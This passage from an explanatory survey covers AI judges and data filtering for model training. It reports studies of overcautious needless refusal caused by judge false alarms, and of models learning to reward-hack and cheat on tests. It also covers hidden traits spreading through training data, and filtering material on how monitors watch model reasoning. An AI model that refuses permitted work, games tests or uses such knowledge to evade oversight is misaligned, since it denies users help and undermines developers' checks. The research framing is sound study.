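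The final labels identified ten confident misses in total. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge that checked uncertain cases in some of the runs, caught none of them. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. This is limited evidence for a shared blind spot, because the two people agreed only slightly better than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They didn't both call any of the ten answers harmful, so the judges may have been right about some of them. The overlap of 15 misses is better evidence because it comes from a larger set of harmful answers.

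Judges also share errors outside safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.

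### When several judges did better than one

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. In one method, GPT-4o scored both answers and flagged the pair if the rejected answer scored higher. In another, six reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, voted on each pair. Yeh and Li then removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels, and trained Llama-3-8B on the result. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers, with higher scores being better:

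| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o alone, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six agree, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the pairs that a majority flagged gave the best score on all four datasets. Reversing the labels on those pairs did worse, partly because many of them had a vague or empty prompt, and the model learns little from such a pair whichever answer is labeled better.

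The comparison doesn't isolate the number of judges, because the committee's six judges were specialized reward models and the single judge was a general-purpose language model. The model that computed the scores was also a reward model and may have shared the committee's preferences. But GPT-4o also favored the committee's method over its own on three of the four datasets when it compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained on uncleaned data.

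Yeh and Li suggest that the committee was better at removing pairs in which both answers are harmful. A single judge has to pick one answer, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee's votes are split. This doesn't quite explain the result, because if six models vote at random, at least four of them flag a pair only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. Perhaps the reward models were better at predicting preferences, or their errors canceled out.

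The two sets of results are compatible. A vote corrects only the errors that a minority of the judges make. Those may be most of the errors in a preference dataset, but a model trained against the same committee could learn to exploit the errors that most of the judges share.

### Where judges make mistakes

Other studies from 2026 tested judges on fixed examples, with no training involved. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy, and three people confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Four small language models then judged whether recorded actions of AI agents complied with the policy. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. After that subtraction, moving the policy's exceptions to a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's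 verdicts. Weng and colleagues call this the maximum, though their results also include a 10.4% change for Gemini 3 Flash when the policy's sentences were restructured.

Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. For GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, the figure was 31%, but rewording the policy didn't change its verdicts more often than repeating the same prompt did, so those changes were probably random. Developers normally keep the policy's wording fixed for a whole training run, so errors caused by the wording don't cancel out as random errors partly do.

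Judges can also fail to adjust when the definition of safety changes. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one.

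The judges could apply the altered definitions to some extent. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", they changed more than twice as many verdicts. Explaining unfamiliar slang also improved their accuracy. The judges therefore seem able to use new facts, but they seem to revert to the definition they learned in training when the label is "unsafe". A developer who writes a custom policy may therefore reward a model for following the policy of the company that made the judge instead.

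Weng and colleagues found judges to be much more flexible. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. But the new policy only changed how serious a violation had to be, and the researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Judges may more readily become lenient on close calls than start treating a whole subject as safe.

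How much judges agree depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as judges of GPT-4o-mini's answers. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. When the judges rated whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, but −0.04 for advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while other judges labeled most of them safe. The choice of judge would therefore affect whether a model trained on its scores learned to answer or refuse these questions. Vishnubhotla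 and colleagues warn that using several judges doesn't guarantee reliability.

### How false alarms teach needless refusal

A judge that checks only for harm gives refusals full marks. Suppose it gives 1 to an answer it passes and 0 to one it flags, and wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers on some subject. Developers may also add a bonus *b* for helpful answers. The average rewards are then:

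answering = 1 − *f* + *b*

refusing = 1

Answering earns more reward than refusing only if the bonus for answering, *b*, is larger than the false-alarm rate, *f*. Without a bonus, even a false-alarm rate of 1% favors refusal. If the false alarms are concentrated on one subject, such as drug doses, the refusals probably will be too.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-4B was trained on harmful prompts with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward. In the mode without step-by-step reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so most of those refusals were appropriate. But if the rate covers the whole test, the model refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

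The developers then used a second model to score helpfulness and capped the reward at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 1.9% of this model's answers unsafe, down from 35.3% before training, but a much larger language model rated 13.5% unsafe, down from 52.5%. The larger model may just be stricter, or the remaining harm may be a kind that small safety classifiers tend to miss.

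Lee and colleagues penalized refusals on borderline and ordinary prompts from the start, with mixed results. They tested for needless refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. With Jev's probability as the reward, Llama's refusal rate fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other, but Qwen's rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. Jev had made no confident false alarms in the test before training. Qwen's refusals may have risen anyway because GRPO can penalize a harmless answer with a 4% probability of harm as heavily as a harmful one if the other seven answers to the same prompt are refusals.

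Sending Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's refusal rate to 49.7% and 39.3%. Among the human-labeled answers in this uncertain group, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. These false alarms can't fully explain the increase, because when GPT-4o-mini judged every answer to a harmful prompt, Llama's refusal rate stayed close to the original, at 29.7% and 31.5%.

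Adding a reward for helpfulness on borderline and ordinary prompts made Llama's answers better than the original model's in most comparisons, according to gpt-oss. It also reduced Llama's compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests to 3.3% or less. But the models still refused too many OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Llama refused 42.8% in one run and 22.9% in the other, and Qwen refused 70.2% and 26.6%.

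## Filtering out bad behavior: traits that content labels miss

The labelers described so far look for content that a careful reader could in principle find in a text, such as a slur, a laboratory protocol or a harmful answer. Sometimes the goal is instead to keep a model from learning a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users or cheat on tasks. A model can pick up a disposition from training data even when the labeler makes no mistakes.

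*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Each reward was correct, because the agent had collected the coin. But training strengthens whatever led to the reward, which here was running right.

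Language models can go wrong in the same way. A label usually concerns the final answer, but training also makes the reasoning and word choices that led to it more likely.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with coding problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating, with a special rule for the wrong one. The experiment had three steps:

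1. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write such special rules. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. A language model judge and a manual check removed the remaining cheating, which left 146 answers.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those answers, but without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

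The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, training on the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

The reasoning before the code is a more likely cause than labeling errors. In one problem, a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model considered "a simple conditional structure" to get around the error, then wrote a correct program. The label "honest" is right for the program, but training on the whole answer also teaches the model to think about workarounds when nobody has asked for them. In half of the 146 answers, the model mentioned the test cases. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Azarbal read many of the answers and found only two or three cases of cheating that the judge had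 missed, which she removed, so labeling errors are an unlikely explanation.

The same answers also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which often cheated before training, cheated less afterward, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. This pattern makes sense if each model learns mainly what is new to it. Training would then lead a model that seldom thinks about cheating to start thinking about it, and one that often cheats to stop short of doing so.

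The experiment was small and covered one kind of task. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. They think this effect is "almost certainly not" why today's leading models cheat. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, uses the effect to reduce cheating by reversing the contrast between the two prompts, so that the training prompt is the more permissive one.

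### Traits hidden in number sequences

A stricter labeler could have dropped the answers with suspicious reasoning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) used training data with nothing suspicious to find. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies passed those on too, even after Cloud, Le and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

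A filter that judges one item at a time is unlikely to catch this. Suppose the teacher's love of owls leads it to write the digit 7 in 11% of positions instead of 10%. A 7 in a random sequence isn't suspicious, but 10,000 sequences of ten digits will contain about 11,000 sevens instead of 10,000. That difference is more than ten standard deviations, and a student that trains on all the sequences can learn it.

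The real signal is subtler than one favorite digit. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judging single items more strictly doesn't address the problem either, because a stricter judge still checks for references to the trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the judge let a math solution through only if it put the chance of any reference to the animal below one in 100 million.

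Gisler and colleagues showed that the effect occurs with sentences as well as numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. One judge dropped paraphrases that changed the meaning, a keyword filter dropped any related to the animal, and a second judge disagreed with only about 2% of what was left. Students trained on the paraphrases still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more. For three other animals the increase was under four points, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

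The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher reword sentences that insulted dolphins. Its students' preference for dolphins rose by almost as much, 18.1 points. A labeler that goes by meaning would have correctly classed those sentences as hostile to dolphins.

### Why the student has to match the teacher

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through steering, the method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Let *h*(*p*, *x*) be a model's activations for a request *x* under a system prompt *p*. They computed two directions:

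*v*(teacher) = average of *h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*), both in the original model

*v*(student) = average of *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) in the student − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) in the original model

As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its direction became closely aligned with the teacher's. When the researchers removed *v*(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait.

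Steering a model toward a preference for owls also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student that started from the same parameters can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it prefer owls. A different model represents owls differently, so imitating the numbers doesn't give it the preference. Steering OLMo toward a trait made it worse at predicting the number sequences that Qwen, a different model, wrote with the same trait. The theory also accounts for traits that don't transfer. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, steering never made Qwen name the animal as its favorite, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

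Other studies from 2026 found that the effect is real but easily lost. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained the whole model. The prompt also mattered. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only with low-rank training such as LoRA. It's unclear whether this applies to the strongest original results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

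When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In Qwen, the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favorite politician rose from about 0.06% to 78%. But when the teacher's favorite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the student became less likely to name it.

These limits make it unlikely that a trait will accidentally spread from one company's model to another's through generated text. Developers who fine-tune a model on its own outputs have more reason to worry, because the teacher and student then match. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student became the next teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations but didn't disappear.

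A judge can pass on a trait without writing any training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote all the answers, and a judge with a hidden preference only scored them. Some answers become more likely whenever the student's own preference shifts toward the trait. If the judge tends to score those answers above the student's other attempts, rewarding them also shifts the student's preference toward the trait. The researchers detected no transfer from judges built on a different model. The scores can carry the trait even when each one is reasonable, so this differs from a model exploiting its judge's errors.

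### Persona vectors as a data filter

If reading the data isn't enough, developers can examine how a model processes it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persona Vectors* for malice, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and a tendency to make things up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, gives the formula:

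*v* = average of *h*(*x*) over answers that show the trait − average of *h*(*x*) over answers that don't

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's average activation over the words of an answer *x*. The model writes both sets of answers itself, under opposite instructions. The result is much like the teacher's direction in the owl experiment.

To screen a training example, Chen, Arditi and colleagues compared the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

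score = (*h*(dataset answer) − *h*(model's own answer)) · *v*/‖*v*‖

A high score means that the dataset answer lies further in the direction of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. The comparison matters because some requests move any answer in that direction, and training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes the model little.

The researchers applied this to real chat data after a language model had removed answers that openly showed the trait. Training on the high-scoring answers that remained still strengthened the trait. Some of these answers were romantic role-play, which encouraged sycophancy. Others responded to requests too vague to fulfill, which can look harmless but encouraged the model to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

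Developers have to name a trait before they can compute its vector, and a vector for sycophancy may not flag data that teaches cheating. Some methods that use a model's internals also don't work on data as opaque as number sequences. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that use a model's gradients to trace its behavior to training examples, and found that filtering with them wasn't reliable.

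Results on ordinary text are more encouraging. *Concept Influence* (2026) grouped training examples by the concepts they activate in a model, and picked out harmful examples more precisely than influence functions, a standard tracing method. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language model classifier extra signals that predict how a dataset will change a model's behavior. On 1,000 chat examples that had passed content moderation, this filter led to the least misbehavior in all four models tested, tying with the ordinary classifier in one. Removing half the examples at random gave the worst result in three of the four, so the benefit didn't come from training on less data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a similar forecast for preference data, and that forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in what a model learned. Goodfire is building the method into a product.

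### Removing text about AI from pretraining

A model can also pick up a tendency from text that only describes it. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained Anthropic models on invented documents about a version of Claude that games its tasks to get a high reward. The documents discussed this behavior without giving examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of this behavior rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents about a Claude that never games its tasks lowered it to 3.5%.

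The web contains plenty of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers remove this text from the training data. The researchers used a two-stage blocklist, with one stage for general discussion of AI and one for negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the documents for the main phase of training. They replaced these with repeats of other documents, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the result, and compared it with an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

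They trained two more models on unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems choose either the harmful or the good action in a high-stakes situation. To test all four, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful one:

| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
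|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped. A model that didn't understand the questions would choose the harmful action about half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the filtered model's lower rates. But the blocklist also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the experiment can't show that the negative portrayals caused the harmful choices.

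Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The 9% figure calls for some caution because the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, with an average of 2,815 positive documents for each. The drop from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence, although those questions have the same format and also come from writing on AI safety.

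Tice and colleagues suggest that the good examples worked because they often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. The argument for keeping some toxic text in training data is similar.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behavior. Given a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AI. The model trained on extra documents about harmful AI now did better than the unfiltered one, so the harmful effect of bad examples in pretraining doesn't always last. Each model was trained only once, and chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

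### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on the same number about harmful AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using math, coding and question-answering tasks but no safety training.

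On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On chat-based tests, the two models trained on extra documents did about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. Of those two, the model trained on documents about harmful AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, while the other was less likely to blackmail. On tests where the models worked as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average.

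OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI safety more prominent, whichever action the AI in them took. The experiment is a reason to be cautious when interpreting answers to two-option questions. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because OpenAI trained an existing model on additional documents and didn't remove any from its original training data.

### Should developers filter this material?

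Supporters of filtering worry that stories about misbehaving AI teach models to misbehave, as the results on reward hacking suggest. They also worry that a model could use what it reads about its own tests and safeguards. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) focuses on the second worry. Its LessWrong version proposes removing documents about how models work internally and how to detect dangerous models, and predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability.

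*Consider keeping your threat models private* goes further and suggests that researchers share new ideas about how AI could cause harm only with people who can act on them. It concedes that this would shut out independent researchers and lose the benefit of open discussion. It also notes that Hu and colleagues needed a lot of text to get their effect. Their documents about reward hacking totaled about 150 million tokens, and realistic post-training removed the worst behavior, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program.

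The main argument against filtering is that a model may need this material to recognize its own bad behavior. If a flawed training task rewards cheating, a model that has read about reward hacking has some basis for seeing the cheating as a known fault that developers want to avoid, while one that hasn't may draw broader and worse conclusions about how it should behave. The two-option questions can't test this because they involve no training on flawed tasks. OpenAI's chat results are loosely consistent with the argument, since even documents about harmful AI did no damage and sometimes seemed to help.

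Filtering would also make models less useful for AI safety research and worse at answering the public's questions about AI safety. The 2023 essay proposes training a model without the material, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning a copy on alignment research. This requires a reliable check. Filtering would at least make one kind of check more informative, because if a model sought power without having read about AI systems that do, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

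If the concern is how a model expects an AI to behave, Tice and colleagues' results favor adding good examples over removing bad ones. Filtering makes more sense for details of particular tests and monitoring methods, because, as with weapons knowledge, a model can't exploit a detail it has never seen. Tice and colleagues make an exception for this kind of material, for example detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Such a narrow filter would remove far less than 9% of the training data, though a model with a search tool could still look up published details.

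## How to audit the labeler, the data and the trained model

Developers can look for a labeler's mistakes in the labels used to build it, in the data it sorted and in the model trained on that data. No single check finds every kind of mistake. The table lists six checks in a sensible order, roughly from least to most work.

| Step | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every label to its source | Tests that share a source with the labeler | Whether the shared source caused mistakes |
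| Read a sample of unflagged documents | The overall rate of misses | Misses concentrated in a rare kind of text |
| Correct the flagged rate for known error | How common the target really is | Which items have the wrong label |
| Compare two labelers | Targets that only one of them catches | Targets that both miss |
| Break error rates down by group | Blind spots that somebody thought to test | Blind spots that nobody thought of |
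| Test the trained model | What the mistakes did to the model | Effects on subjects outside the tests |

### Tracing the labels

For every label, developers should record who or what assigned it, under which instructions, and from which text. They should keep the same kind of record for every test, then look for models and texts that appear in both sets of records. For O'Brien and colleagues, these records would show that the word list, the classifier, the recall test, the 1,000 additional exam questions and the simulated attacks all draw on the WMDP forget set. A developer could then see, before training anything, that all five share that set's gaps.

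The record should also describe the conditions under which people labeled. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended products existed in a catalog, and compared its verdicts with human labels. But the labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, which probably pulled their answers toward it and made the judge look more accurate.

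A shared source is only a reason to test for bias. The judge in that study came from the same company as one of the four models it judged, and on 14 of that model's recommendations it was stricter than the human labelers by a single item. That difference is too small to settle whether the judge treats its own company's models differently.

Weng and colleagues propose a Judge Card for language model judges that lists the model's version, the audit date, the number of repeated runs and the rule for turning the model's text into a verdict. It also gives a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the judge applies a policy. The score falls if verdicts change when only the policy's wording does, if a more lenient policy makes verdicts stricter, or if many of the changed verdicts concern clear cases. The judges they tested scored between 0.03 and 0.70. The test takes eight calls per item, three with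 the same prompt and five with rewritten policies. A judge can score well and still be consistently wrong, so the card reports accuracy separately.

### Reading what the labeler passed

Checking flagged documents measures precision, but misses are by definition among the unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers read *n* random unflagged documents and find no targets. If the true share of targets is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

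(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of n documents contains no targets, the 95% upper confidence bound on the target rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a sample of 3,000 documents with no targets, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

Even a small share of missed documents is a large number in a training corpus. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues let through about 375 million documents in the main phase of training. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and found no targets, that result would still be compatible with about 375,000 misses and a recall of 91%. To show that recall was at least 99%, they would need to read about 29,000 documents without finding a target. At a minute per document, this would take one person about 12 weeks of full-time work, which a large developer could manage.

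The bound also holds only if reviewers recognize every target they read. If they recognize only 80% and find none in 3,000 documents, the upper bound rises to 0.125%. If they recognize every target and find one, it rises to about 0.16%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find concentrated misses. In the earlier example, a filter missed 100 Portuguese documents among the 915,500 it kept. A random sample of 3,000 kept documents would have a 72% chance of containing none of them. The sample could be clean and the bound correct even though the model had trained on every Portuguese document on the target subject in the corpus.

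Developers can find more misses per hour by sampling heavily where misses are likely, usually just below the threshold. They then have to weight the results back to the whole corpus. Suppose a labeler passes 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of which score just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 from each group:

| Score | Documents | Read | Targets found | Each one stands for | Estimated targets |
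|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 documents | 500 |
| Far below | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 documents | 990 |

The weighted estimate is 1,490 misses. Without the weights, the estimate from 51 targets in 2,000 documents would be 25,500. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only three targets on average, so reviewers would learn much less from it about what the labeler gets wrong.

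However, two thirds of the estimate depends on a single document, and the 95% interval for the lower-scoring group runs from about 25 to 5,500 targets. The labeler's blind spots tend to be in that group, because it gives low scores to kinds of text it doesn't recognize. So sampling near the threshold helps developers set the threshold, but it doesn't replace reading low-scoring documents.

A word list has no scores, but the number of listed terms in a document can serve the same purpose. O'Brien and colleagues dropped documents with two or more terms, so reviewers could read extra documents with exactly one. To find errors further from that cutoff, reviewers need a signal that doesn't come from the labeler. When OpenAI built its image filters, for example, it searched for the nearest neighbors of known misses.

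### Correcting a flagged rate for known error

Sometimes developers only want to know how common a target is, for example how often a model's answers are harmful. The share that a labeler flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Let *θ* be the true share of targets, *r* the labeler's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate on harmless items. The labeler flags a share *r* of the targets and a share *f* of everything else:

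flagged rate = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *θ*, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*θ* = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the formula for language model judges and estimating *r* and *f* on a calibration set of items with known true labels.

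The labeler in the first worked example had a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, and flagged 84,500 of 1,000,000 documents. The formula gives (0.0845 − 0.08) / (0.98 − 0.08) = 0.005, or 5,000 documents, which is correct. But if the developer had measured the false-alarm rate as 7.5%, the estimate would be about 10,500 documents, and at 8.5% it would be negative. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point would take more than 11,000 labeled harmless documents, and even that wouldn't be precise enough here. The correction works much better when the target is common or false alarms are rare.

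*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, then adjusted the flagged rate to account for the judge's errors. On the calibration set, the judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others. With those error rates, a flagged rate of 10% becomes a corrected rate of 8.1%. A flagged rate below 3.2% gives a negative result, which the researchers set to zero.

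Three false alarms in 94 pairs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Correcting the same flagged rate of 10% would give just over 10% at the low end of that range and about 1% at the high end. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times, resampling both the papers and the judge's error rates each time. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating one of the error rates on a movie catalog, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

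Weak labelers are even harder to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable as *r* gets close to *f*. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags one item in ten, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%, and the paper presents even that range as a rough illustration. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can produce a useful estimate from a flagged rate of zero.

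The formula also assumes that the error rates haven't changed since calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one calibration for several models works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. This is least likely for a model trained against the judge. In the earlier example of undetected harm spreading during training, 59% of the final model's answers were harmful and the judge flagged none. A developer who applied the formula with the judge's original recall of 90% would estimate a harm rate of zero.

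A method called PPI++ avoids this assumption by starting from human labels on the model in question:

estimate = target share in the human-labeled sample + *λ* × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people find that 6% of a random sample of answers are harmful, while the judge flags 5% of that sample and 4% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more harm than the full set, so with *λ* = 1 the estimate falls from 6% to 5%. In practice, auditors choose *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. The drawback is that people have to label a new sample for every model.

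These corrections don't fix individual labels. The catalog judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on about 200 items, and because the two partly cancel out, its overall rate was off by only four percentage points. That is fairly good for estimating a rate, but if someone used the same judge to filter data, all 24 mistakes would affect which items were kept.

### Estimating misses with a second labeler

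With two labelers, an auditor can estimate how many targets both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose one labeler finds 800 targets and another finds 600, with people confirming all of them, and 480 are on both lists. The second labeler found 480 of the first one's 800, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all targets, its 600 finds imply a total of 1,000:

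total = 800 × 600 / 480 = 1,000

Together the labelers found 800 + 600 − 480 = 920 different targets, so about 80 are still in the data.

Now suppose there are another 200 targets that neither labeler can recognize, perhaps because both learned from English examples. These targets appear on neither list, so the three numbers and the resulting estimate of 1,000 stay the same. The developer believes the two labelers together caught 92% of the targets, but they caught 920 of 1,200, or 77%.

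Capture-recapture would have failed badly with the judges that Lee and colleagues tested. Of 267 answers that people had labeled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29, including 15 that both passed. If every other answer counts as caught, Jev caught 237, Llama Guard caught 238 and both caught 223. From these counts, capture-recapture estimates a total of 253 harmful answers, only one more than the 252 that at least one judge caught, so it would have missed 14 of the 15 that both judges passed.

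Labelers with opposite strengths cause the reverse error. If a word list finds 500 targets, mostly in scientific papers, and a classifier finds another 500, mostly in forum posts, the two sets might share only 50. The formula would then give 5,000, which could be far too high. Estimating the totals for papers and forum posts separately would reduce this error, but would not correct for targets that both labelers miss.

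The method is therefore best treated as a minimum when the labelers share training data or a base model. A second labeler is more informative if it has different reference labels and works differently. Specialists searching the corpus by hand could also replace it, although they have their own blind spots.

### Breaking error rates down

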